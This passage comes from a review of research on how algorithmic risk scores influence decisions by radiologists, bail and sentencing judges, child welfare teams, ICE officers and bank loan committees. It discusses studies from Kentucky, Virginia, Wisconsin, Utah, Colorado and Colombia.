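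The promotion experiment suggests a remedy, putting numbers on both sides. A report could show the chance that a defendant will miss court next to the chance that someone like them will lose a job if detained. When Chang and colleagues gave both likelihoods as numbers, people's choices were close to those made with words alone. They did not test this with risk scores, and a court would need good data on the effects of detention to estimate the chance of job loss.

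### Radiologists who gave both an estimate and a decision

The most direct way to find out whether a score changes the decision rule is to ask the same person for an estimate and a decision, with and without the score. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) did this in medicine, with 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible condition, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They read some cases with predictions from an AI system and others without.

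The predictions changed the radiologists' estimates modestly, reducing their average distance from the AI's by 18%. The radiologists did not become more accurate on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-ray. The predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when they were uncertain.

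Professionals may therefore adjust their estimates much less than Green and Chen's online participants, who lowered their estimates of loan default by 14 points.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the paired answers to estimate each radiologist's threshold. They fitted a logistic regression of the follow-up decision on the odds the radiologist had reported, and found the odds at which the radiologist was equally likely to recommend follow-up or not. These odds measure how bad the radiologist considers a false alarm compared with a missed condition. For the two main conditions, the median was about 0.49, which the formula for p* converts to a threshold of 33%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.27 to 1.26, or thresholds from 21% to 56%, so radiologists who gave the same odds for an X-ray would often have disagreed about whether to recommend follow-up.

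The published analysis does not show whether the AI moved these thresholds, because it combines decisions made with and without the AI's predictions. It lets the threshold vary only by radiologist and by condition. The researchers needed the thresholds to work out when a hospital should leave a case to the AI, to a radiologist, or to both.

The radiologist data could be used to answer the question by adding two terms to the regression, one for whether the radiologist saw a prediction and one for whether the prediction changed the effect of the reported odds (b2 and b3 in Green and Chen's model). Some of the radiologists read the same X-rays with and without a prediction, in one group at least two weeks apart, so the comparison could hold the person and the case constant. Because each decision is paired with that radiologist's own estimate, closer agreement among radiologists would not be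 mistaken for a stronger effect of estimated risk on decisions, as it could be in the bail experiment.

Even clear evidence from radiology would apply only indirectly to courts. An unnecessary follow-up test harms a patient far less than unnecessary detention harms a defendant. Radiologists also estimate probabilities as part of their job, so asking for an estimate is less likely to change their decisions than those of participants in a bail experiment.

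## Bail and sentencing courts that use the tools

Courts don't record judges' estimates of risk, so researchers look for events that should change only the estimates or only the decision rule. One occurred in Kentucky in June 2011, when the state began telling judges what to do with risk scores they already had.

### New advice about old scores in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. In the version of the tool the state introduced in March 2011, a court employee answered twelve questions about the defendant and added up the points. A pending case added seven points, more than twice as many as any other answer. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The employee then phoned a judge and could share the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within minutes whether the defendant would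 have to post money to leave jail. In a later Kentucky case that McKay describes, a judge set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

A state law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change how risk was scored. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

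The legislature was asking judges to waive money bail much more often. About 90% of cases scored below 14, the high-risk line, but judges had been waiving money bail in only about a third of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

The judges in Albright's study already had access to the risk levels. If recommendations influence judges only by giving them information about risk, this one should have had no effect on their decisions.

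Albright's first comparison follows about 131,000 cases over time. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13, while bail for high-risk defendants hardly changed. The same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses. Albright excluded those offenses because the change could have altered the mix of people who came before a judge.

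Her second comparison covers only defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation. Judges waived money bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the line than just above it. Part of this gap had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for defendants below the line and "high" for those above it, and defendants just above it were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, compared with a base of 16% among defendants with 14 points.

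Starting in June 2011, the law also required the phone call to cover the risk level. If many judges had been deciding without it, some of the 6.2 points could come from judges changing their estimates of risk once they heard the label "moderate." Albright measures the label's effect at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

| Gap in lenient bail between the two sides of the line | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
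|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (label and recommendation differ) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk (only the label differs) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The label produced a gap of 9.9 points at the lower line once every judge had to hear it. The earlier gap was 7.9 points, or 80% as large, which suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases. Extending the labels to the other 20% could have added at most a fifth of the label's effect at the upper line. Since 80% of that effect had to fit within the old gap of 6.5 points, the full effect was at most 6.5 / 0.80 = 8.1 points. The recommendation's own effect therefore lies between 6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1 = 4.6 points and the full 6.2 points, which makes lenient bail about 30–40% more common in these marginal cases.

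The range is calculated as if the 80% were exact, although that figure comes from less than three months of cases from before the law. Under the same formula, the lower end would be 1.9 points if judges had been using the labels in 60% of cases, and about zero if they had been using them in half.

A simpler check doesn't depend on this figure. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk points. Judges could see without a tool that these people were low risk, yet the share for whom they waived money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the law, from 66%.

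Albright concludes that algorithms can affect decisions "through preferences as well as predictions." Her study provides the best evidence from real courts that a tool can change the decision rule, though it doesn't completely rule out a change in judges' estimates of risk. The labels came without probabilities, so a judge could have taken the law as a sign that "moderate" defendants were safer than the word suggests. This explanation is less plausible for defendants with no points.

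The reason for the change is less certain. Albright attributes it to judges having less to fear from a mistake because, as she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature." But this recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should do what the legislature wanted, which would also change the rule.

The Kentucky result supports Green and Chen's broader claim that a tool can do more than inform decisions. It doesn't test their specific finding, because they compared a score with no score, while Albright compared a score plus advice with a score alone. The result is also relevant to the critics' fear that these tools make judges harsher, because the advice in Kentucky was lenient and judges' decisions became more lenient.

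Waiving money bail more often did little to reduce Kentucky's jail population. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessments became mandatory. But in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson, who was the first to study the law, and Jennifer Doleac report that it had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. More releases without bail need not mean fewer people in jail, because some of those released would otherwise have paid bail and gone home.

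### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Stevenson and Doleac also studied sentencing in Virginia. According to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to build a risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines. The state had lengthened sentences for violent crimes in the 1990s, and to make room, it wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison.

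From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug offenses, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines called for jail or prison. If the score was low enough, the box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked on the cover sheet that went to the judge. The judge could find the score itself in the worksheets, but they did not include the probability of a new crime.

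*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants with scores just either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Further from the cutoff, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

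These changes cancelled out, so overall incarceration stayed the same. Formally, the tool only recommended leniency, but judges apparently took an empty recommendation box as a reason to be stricter. Kentucky's judges had not reacted this way when they received no advice about high-risk defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave harsher sentences to defendants with high risk scores and milder ones to those with low scores. The judges may have given more weight to risk, as participants did in Green and Chen's bail experiment. Or they may have weighed risk as before but come to agree with the tool about who was risky. Stevenson and Doleac had no record of the judges' own risk estimates, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

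If judges had learned who was dangerous and locked up more of those people, crime should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Their main estimate is a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. This counts only slightly against the idea that judges' estimates of risk improved, because reoffending is so hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in it, so a modest improvement in judges' estimates might not show up in the data.

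Judges also often ignored the tool's recommendations. They diverted only 44% of the people it recommended for diversion, and 16% of the others. Age was an important reason. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, more than the 9 points for five or more earlier terms in jail or prison, although courts have traditionally treated youth as a partial excuse. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23.

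Judges might have spared young people because they knew something about them that the tool did not. To test whether better information about risk explained the overrides, Stevenson and Doleac built a more flexible prediction model, but it did not help explain which recommendations judges rejected. Judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people, which again looks more like mercy than prediction. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the overrides as "suggestive of alternative objectives."

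This limits how far the laboratory finding applies to judges. Green and Chen's participants had known about bail for only a few minutes, while judges already have a settled view of how much youth should count. Virginia's judges mostly kept to that view, but not entirely. After the tool arrived, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 points for defendants under 23 relative to older ones. The researchers' simulation estimated that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed the tool completely. The 4-point rise could mean that judges came to see young people as more dangerous, or that they gave danger more weight relative to youth.

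The tool's influence also seems to have faded over the years. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the results, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

Statewide, the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants did not detectably change, though the data can't rule out that Black defendants' sentences grew by up to 12% relative to white defendants' sentences. But among the half of judges who reacted most to the cutoff, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This increase came partly from Black defendants' higher scores and partly from judges overlooking a high score more readily when the defendant was white.

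### A harsher tool and milder sentences

Virginia introduced its other tool, for sex offenders, in July 2001 to permit longer sentences for the riskiest offenders. Scores above each of three cutoffs raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%. As planned, people just above the first cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. But after the tool was introduced, sentences for rape fell by about 24% on average, and the likelihood of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points.

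*The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports that punishment became harsher for sexual assault, where the tool raised the minimum sentence as well as the maximum. For rape, the tool changed only the maximum, so judges could still give lower sentences.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the tool gave judges a "political shield," because a judge could cite a low score if someone who received a light sentence offended again. Several judges suggested this explanation to the researchers.

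This is better evidence of a changed rule than Virginia's nonviolent tool provides. The sex offender tool only ranked people against each other, so judges couldn't have learned from it that people convicted of rape reoffend less often than they had thought. A judge might still have lowered the estimate for someone ranked low, but should then have raised it for someone ranked high. Stevenson and Doleac point to the same fear of blame that Albright uses to explain Kentucky, and judges again became more lenient. But nobody measured that fear directly, and people convicted of sex offenses made up only 3% of the sample.

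### Random assignment in Wisconsin and Utah

Changes in the law rarely come alone, which is why Albright and Stevenson and Doleac needed such careful comparisons. A randomized trial avoids the difficulty. In Dane County, Wisconsin, from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not influence which cases came with the PSA. (The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* calls the officials who made these decisions court commissioners. The research papers call them judges.)

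Imai and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 defendants and found that the PSA made little overall difference. Judges required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it, calculated from the breakdown in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

Utah's trial was larger and took place in four counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests from it. Judges made the first release decision without a hearing, using a file with the charges, the police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal history the judge looked up. For about half of defendants, chosen at random, the file also included the PSA. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without bail when they did not have the PSA and 23.6% when they did. That difference is more than six times its standard error.

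In both places, the PSA came with a recommendation. The table groups cases by that recommendation, whether or not the judge saw it. Its figures are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Defendants who did not have to post cash bail | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, tool recommended no cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, tool recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
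| Utah, tool recommended release without bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, tool did not recommend it | 15% | 16% |

In Dane County, judges who saw the PSA became slightly more lenient with people it rated low risk and slightly stricter with people it rated high risk. Green and Chen found the same increase in sensitivity to risk in bail decisions. In Dane County, the two changes were small and nearly cancelled out overall. The increase in leniency was a little less than twice its standard error, and the increase in strictness was a little more than twice. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that overall agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. Judges who saw the PSA still went against it in about a quarter of cases.

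Utah's judges became more lenient where the tool recommended leniency and hardly changed otherwise, much like Kentucky's judges in 2011. As in Kentucky, the tool's advice was more lenient than existing practice. Utah's tool recommended release without bail for about two-thirds of defendants, while judges had been granting it to fewer than one in five. In Dane County, the tool was stricter than the judges. It recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants, while judges required it for a quarter. Each jurisdiction writes its own rule for turning PSA scores into advice, so the PSA's effect on a court may depend partly on how lenient that rule is.

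Neither trial shows whether judges changed their estimates of risk or their decision rules. Random assignment shows that the PSA caused the change, but a judge who learned something from the scores and a judge who wanted protection from blame for a release would have changed their decisions in the same way. Judges also received the scores and the recommendation together, so it is unclear which of them affected the decisions.

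In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated how often judges required cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble, or waived it for people who would not have. This error rate was no lower when judges had the PSA scores. If the scores changed the judges' estimates of risk, they did not improve those estimates enough to lower the error rate.

Imai and colleagues also found hints in the Dane County data that the PSA made judges more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward men it rated as risky. They call these results suggestive, and with only 400 women in the sample, they could easily be due to chance. If the effects are real, judges respond to the same score differently depending on the defendant, which an average decision rule would not show.

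The Utah researchers could use their data to repeat Green and Chen's method with real judges and real defendants. Because there was no hearing, they have everything the judge saw. They could give the same files to other judges, half of them with the PSA, ask how likely each defendant was to be arrested again, and match those estimates with the original decisions. This would still use one group's estimates to explain another group's decisions, which is a weakness of the method, but the decisions would come from judges instead of laypeople working for a flat fee.

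The Utah researchers also used the trial to argue that a judge needs to know more than the chance of a new arrest if the defendant goes free without bail. Whatever the judge does, some defendants will stay out of trouble and others will be arrested again. Bail prevents a crime only for a third group, and for a fourth it may cause one, perhaps because a person loses a job while in jail. An ordinary risk score can't distinguish defendants whose new arrest bail would prevent from those who would be arrested either way.

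The simple threshold formula assumes that a negative decision prevents the bad outcome. That is reasonable for a defendant who stays in jail until trial, but many people pay cash bail and go home. A judge who gives more weight to the score will be harsher toward some people for whom bail achieves nothing. For them, a steeper decision rule is harder to defend as a correction, even if the scores are accurate.

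### Overrides and elections

Judges in all four places could ignore the tool and often did. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (RAND) gives this as the reason the tools have done little to reduce money bail and detention. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes the personal, professional and organizational pressures that lead pretrial officers to override the tools too. A recommendation may therefore reflect an officer's own attitude to risk by the time a judge acts on it.

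Whether an override is a mistake depends on the judge's goal. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. If a bail judge's only task is to release as many people as possible without increasing missed hearings or arrests, these judges should have given the score more weight, and a tool that made them do so would correct a mistake.

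Stevenson and Doleac are more doubtful. They expect that judges' reluctance to jail teenagers and young adults affects bail as well as sentencing. If so, some decisions that look like bad predictions are deliberate choices. Their evidence comes from sentencing, so it applies only partly to bail, but the disagreement matters for whether paying more attention to risk would correct judges' decisions or distort them.

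Elections change how much judges fear blame without changing the defendants. In separate work on judicial elections, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before an election, judges more often follow advice to detain. Judges learn nothing from an approaching election about whether a defendant will come back to court, so a changed estimate of that risk probably doesn't explain the finding. It fits the model in which going against a tool's advice has an extra downside for the judge.

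It is less clear that the tool is responsible. Judges facing voters may become stricter with everyone, and would then agree with more of the tool's detention advice even if they never looked at it. Public attention can have this effect without an election. Albright cites another finding by Angelova and colleagues that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. To show that the tool adds to the pressure, researchers would need to find that judges became stricter before elections mainly when they saw advice to detain, and less so with similar defendants when they had no advice.

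Fear of blame probably played no part in Green and Chen's results, but it could affect judges in a courtroom. It could strengthen the effect Green and Chen found if the tool recommends detention, or counteract it if the tool's recommendation protects the judge from blame for releasing the defendant.

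## Child welfare, immigration detention and lending in practice

Many American counties use risk scores to help child welfare workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. As in bail, a mistake in either direction can do serious harm. A worker who sets a report aside may leave a child in danger, while an investigation can frighten and stigmatize a family that has done nothing wrong. But the workers usually decide in teams, and they know what the caller has just reported, which the score leaves out.

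### A score for every child in a Colorado county

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to review new reports, and they sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a little over half of the 4,681 children in the study, chosen at random by household.

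The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The tool relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency, which workers could look up themselves. It did not use the new allegation. Its AUC was 0.76, slightly higher than that of the pretrial tools courts use. When a score was available, the teams wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time.

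Seeing the score did not change how many children the teams investigated. They investigated high-scoring children at about the same rate as low-scoring ones, whether or not they saw the score.

An earlier draft of the study reported that workers who saw the score seemed to become less likely to investigate high-risk families and more likely to investigate low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills have withdrawn this finding. The shift was small (p = 0.098), and it appeared only because the data included 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool. Halfway through the trial, Grimon and Mills had reported in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* that the score seemed to have the opposite effect, making workers' choices follow risk more closely. Since analyses of this one trial have given three different results, small shifts of this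 kind deserve caution in other studies too.

The teams with scores chose different children to investigate, even though the number stayed the same. Grimon and Mills checked hospital records for injuries, avoidable emergency visits and other signs of maltreatment, and combined them into an index of harm. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, so the teams with scores were apparently better at recognizing which children were safe, though the difference is only 1.8 times its standard error. Across all the children, injury-related hospital visits fell by 21% (p = 0.07), and the harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

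Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on what was new in the report. When the score was available, the teams' notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "new" or "prior," and about 4 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. Workers may also have considered which families a visit would help, instead of which were at greatest risk. Within the past year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. State law also requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, and rules one out if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

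This is close to what supporters of risk assessment hope for, since workers seem to have judged cases better without giving more weight to the score. However, the trial was poorly suited to detecting greater caution. An agency with a fixed number of investigators can't visit many more families, however worried its workers become. The teams without scores also looked up each family in the tool and wrote "No Score" in their notes, so both groups were reminded of risk, and that reminder alone could have made both more cautious.

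The largest change was among Black children with below-median scores. According to the study's regression, teams without the score investigated about 69% of them, compared with 27% of other low-scoring children. With the score, the figures were about 32% and 30%. This is an encouraging contrast with Green and Chen's bail simulation, which had found a wider racial gap. Low scores may simply have corrected workers' exaggerated estimates. But the study included only 170 Black children, and the change is smaller and no longer statistically significant when Grimon and Mills add hospital records of race to the agency's own.

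### Changes at opposite ends of the scale

Two other child welfare studies found that scores did change how often workers intervened, one in cases with the lowest scores and the other in cases with the highest.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, took advantage of a technical limitation in a large western county. Its software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they compared how decisions changed in the two kinds of meeting. Access to scores led workers to investigate fewer low-risk reports, but made no difference for higher-risk ones. The effect was modest and faded over time. (Vaithianathan also led the team that built the tool in the Colorado trial.)

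*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 4,752 child welfare referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a risk score, children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

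Fear of blame could produce either pattern. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that a missed case of abuse can lead to a child's death, bad publicity and political pressure, which gives agencies a reason to investigate too much. A low score may shield a worker who leaves a family alone from blame, much as Albright argues that lenient recommendations shielded Kentucky's judges, while a high score may make it harder to defend doing nothing.

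But better estimates could produce the same patterns. Workers in the western county may have been overestimating the danger in low-risk families, and supervisors in Northampton may have been underestimating it in high-risk ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2022) found that hotline decisions moved closer to a tool's assessments after an agency introduced it, but better estimates could explain that change too.

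### What caseworkers said about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on video recordings of teams' meetings, an unusually direct record of these decisions. Douglas County, Colorado, made the recordings soon after it introduced a similar 1-to-20 score. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports.

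Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they said the tool put too much emphasis on the past or on particular risk factors and lacked information about the context. They did not object to the tool in principle. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which caseworkers changed a decision because of a high score.

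If officials respond only to extreme scores, a rule that describes the average official will miss most of how scores affect decisions. A score of 19 might change a decision that a score of 12 would not. McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to hide borderline scores would also achieve less where officials already disregard many of them.

The score probably influenced more decisions than the two that changed. A transcript can show a caseworker abandoning a stated opinion, but not one who saw the score first and formed an opinion around it. The meetings also took place while the tool was new. Still, the discussions help explain why studies of child welfare tools tend to find small effects. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they could point out that the tool left out the allegation in front of them, which was often a good reason to set the score aside.

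### When "release" disappeared from an immigration tool

The Department of Homeland Security adopted its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decide whom to detain. The department intended the tool to reduce detention by basing decisions on flight risk and danger (Koulish and Evans 2022). At first, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. In 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release, even for people with the lowest risk.

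Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of this change in the tool to measure its effect. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. The tool is a much more plausible cause than a change in the migrants, because there is no reason to think that the people in custody suddenly became twice as hard to release safely.

For people it would once have recommended releasing, the tool now either advised detention or referred the case to a supervisor. Officers followed advice to detain only slightly less often than before, although they should have rejected it much more often if they had been following their own estimates of risk. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

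This looks like a change in the decision rule, but it is hard to say how much of it the tool caused. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the department's explanation that it had modified the tool to match an executive order on immigration enforcement, which called for an end to "catch and release." Officers may have released fewer people because the tool stopped recommending release, because they understood what the administration wanted, or because they expected a supervisor to reverse them. The president had signed the order early in his term, before ICE changed the tool, so the timing helps to separate the tool's effect from the order's, but not from the effect of the message that officers received when ICE made the change.

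When ICE removed the release recommendation, it may also have changed officers' estimates of risk. The recommendation was advice, but it also showed that the tool had rated the person low risk. Officers who relied on it lost that information and may have come to see some low-risk people as more dangerous. Kentucky's 2011 law came closer to isolating the effect of advice, because judges there still received the same risk levels.

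Hausman's result is therefore strong evidence that a tool can help carry out a policy, but weaker evidence about what a score does by itself. It also shows how easily an agency can reverse a tool's purpose. The department introduced this tool to limit detention, but five years later the tool was helping to expand detention.

### Credit committees in Colombia

In Green and Chen's loan experiment, participants who saw a score became more likely to reject applicants at every level of perceived risk. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested default scores with professional lenders at BancaMia, a for-profit Colombian bank whose average loan to a small business was under $1,300. A loan officer visits each business, for example to count the tables a restaurant serves at lunch, and then takes the application to a committee that includes the branch manager. The committee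 can approve the loan, change its terms or reject it. If its members can't decide, they can refer the application to a regional manager or ask the officer for more information.

Over four months in eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures. For some applications, the committee never saw a score, and for some it saw the score from the start. For the rest, the committee made a first decision without the score, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterward and could then change its decision.

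| | No score | Score from the start | Score after a first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Rejected, among those decided | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Scores mainly led committees to settle more cases themselves. They cut the share of undecided cases by about 40%, after adjustment for other differences between applications. Three-quarters of the increase in decisions under the third procedure came before the committee had seen the score, so new information can't explain that part of the effect. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that a score may make people more willing to decide difficult cases, because they can use it to justify themselves if the borrower defaults, but they say they can't identify the exact mechanism.

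The best test of risk aversion compares applications with the same credit score, requested amount and other basic features. Among these, the bank was 0.2 percentage points more likely to issue the loan eventually when the committee had the score (standard error 2.4 points). This shows no sign of the large fall in approvals that Green and Chen found. The comparison holds the tool's prediction constant but not the committee's own estimate of risk. However, the score used only information already in the file.

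Rejections had little room to rise or fall, however, because loan officers had already filtered out weak applicants. Committees without a score rejected only about one of the 298 applications they decided. If a score had doubled the odds of rejection, as it did in the laboratory, the bank would still have made almost the same number of loans. Loan size is a more sensitive measure, because committees often approved a different amount from the one requested, and a more cautious committee could have lent less to the same applicant. The average approved amount hardly changed when committees had a score, with a standard error of only 2%.

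The table does show a small rise in rejections, which began before committees saw the score. Committees may have become more cautious because expecting a score reminded them of risk. Paravisini and Schoar think instead that committees were rejecting difficult applications that a manager would otherwise have rejected later, and they point out that the number of loans issued did not fall. Their explanation is reasonable, but the estimate for loans issued has a standard error of 2.4 points, so it can't rule out the fall of only one point that the extra rejections would cause.

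Committees without scores also began to decide more cases as the trial went on, and the difference between them and committees with scores had disappeared by the third month. Those without scores may have learned to guess the score from the file, in which case the comparison understates the score's effect. Paravisini and Schoar therefore also compared the eight branches with similar ones outside the trial. They found no detectable change in the number of loans or the total amount lent, while defaults fell by 1.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

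The bank trial is reassuring about commercial lending but is weaker evidence about a government program like the one in Green and Chen's scenario, because BancaMia's committees had no social goal, such as helping poor homeowners, that they might neglect when given a score.

### Why the effects differ

Scores led workers in one county to leave more low-risk families alone and supervisors in another to intervene more with high-risk ones. Scores barely changed the number of investigations in Colorado or loans in Colombia, while the change in ICE's advice sharply reduced releases. Tools don't always make officials harsher, and the same tool can affect different offices differently.

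Part of the difference may come from which mistakes have consequences for the person deciding. A child welfare worker has more to fear from missing a case of abuse than from making a needless visit. If an ICE officer orders a release against the tool's advice, a supervisor may reverse it. BancaMia's committees had a reason to avoid both rejecting good borrowers and approving bad ones, because their bonuses grew with the number and size of their loans but fell if borrowers did not repay. That may have kept them from becoming more cautious. Green and Chen paid their participants a flat fee, so the participants lost nothing by rejecting good borrowers.

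The meaning of a high score also varies. A lender who rejects an applicant avoids the default, and an officer who detains someone largely prevents them from disappearing. But a high score in Colorado predicted foster care, which the agency itself decides, and not whether an investigation would help, so a worker could believe the score completely and still see no reason to send an investigator. Scores probably influence decisions more when they predict exactly the outcome that the harsher option prevents.

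Officials have a reason to keep using their own judgment when they know things that the tool does not. Colorado's teams had the new allegation, and BancaMia's committees included the person who had visited the business. The laboratory participants had only a short profile, and the model had already used most of it. Grimon and Mills believe that the teams' separate knowledge was important to the tool's success, but they did not vary it. Researchers could test the idea by repeating the loan experiment and giving half the participants an extra page about each applicant's home and family. If the score raised rejections less in that half, the short profiles would explain part of the original laboratory result.

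## Whether people notice the change

Officials who noticed that a score was making them harsher could correct for it. After participants in the 2021 experiment made their last decision, Green and Chen surveyed them to see whether they had noticed this effect.

### What participants said after deciding

People who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than people who had not. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each setting, but statistically significant (p = 0.003 for bail and 0.001 for loans). Yet the decisions of those who had seen scores had shifted toward more attention to risk.

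Participants also divided 100 points among four goals to show how much a judge or government loan officer should value each one.

| Average points | No score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Bail: incapacitation | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| Bail: freedom | 25.8 | 26.7 |
| Bail: rehabilitation | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| Bail: deterrence | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Loans: likelihood to pay | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| Loans: equity | 21.5 | 22.6 |
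| Loans: economic development | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| Loans: neighborhood stability | 17.9 | 18.8 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though the survey was large enough to detect a fairly small one. Based on the p-values, scores are unlikely to have raised the points for incapacitation (preventing crime by locking people up) or likelihood to pay by more than about one.

Green and Chen conclude that participants did not seem to recognize how the score had affected them. But the points question was about what officials should value, and participants had no chance to say what they had done. Someone who believed that repayment deserves 40 points and knew they had just been stricter than that would give the same answer as someone who believed the same but had not noticed being stricter.

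The list of bail goals also matched the task poorly. It left out getting the defendant back to court, although failure to return was one of the two risks the score measured. Participants gave 43 of their 100 points to deterrence and rehabilitation, which are mainly aims of punishment, so many may have been thinking about criminal justice in general.

Participants may also have reported no change in their values because there was none, in which case the survey does not show that they missed a change. If scores made the bail rule steeper only by bringing people's estimates closer together, nobody's threshold moved. If loan participants just rejected the worst-looking fifth of applicants, they had no new concern about risk to report.

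Participants' confidence did not reflect the change either. Even those who made loan predictions, and became much more accurate when they saw scores, felt no more confident.

### Stated importance and actual choices

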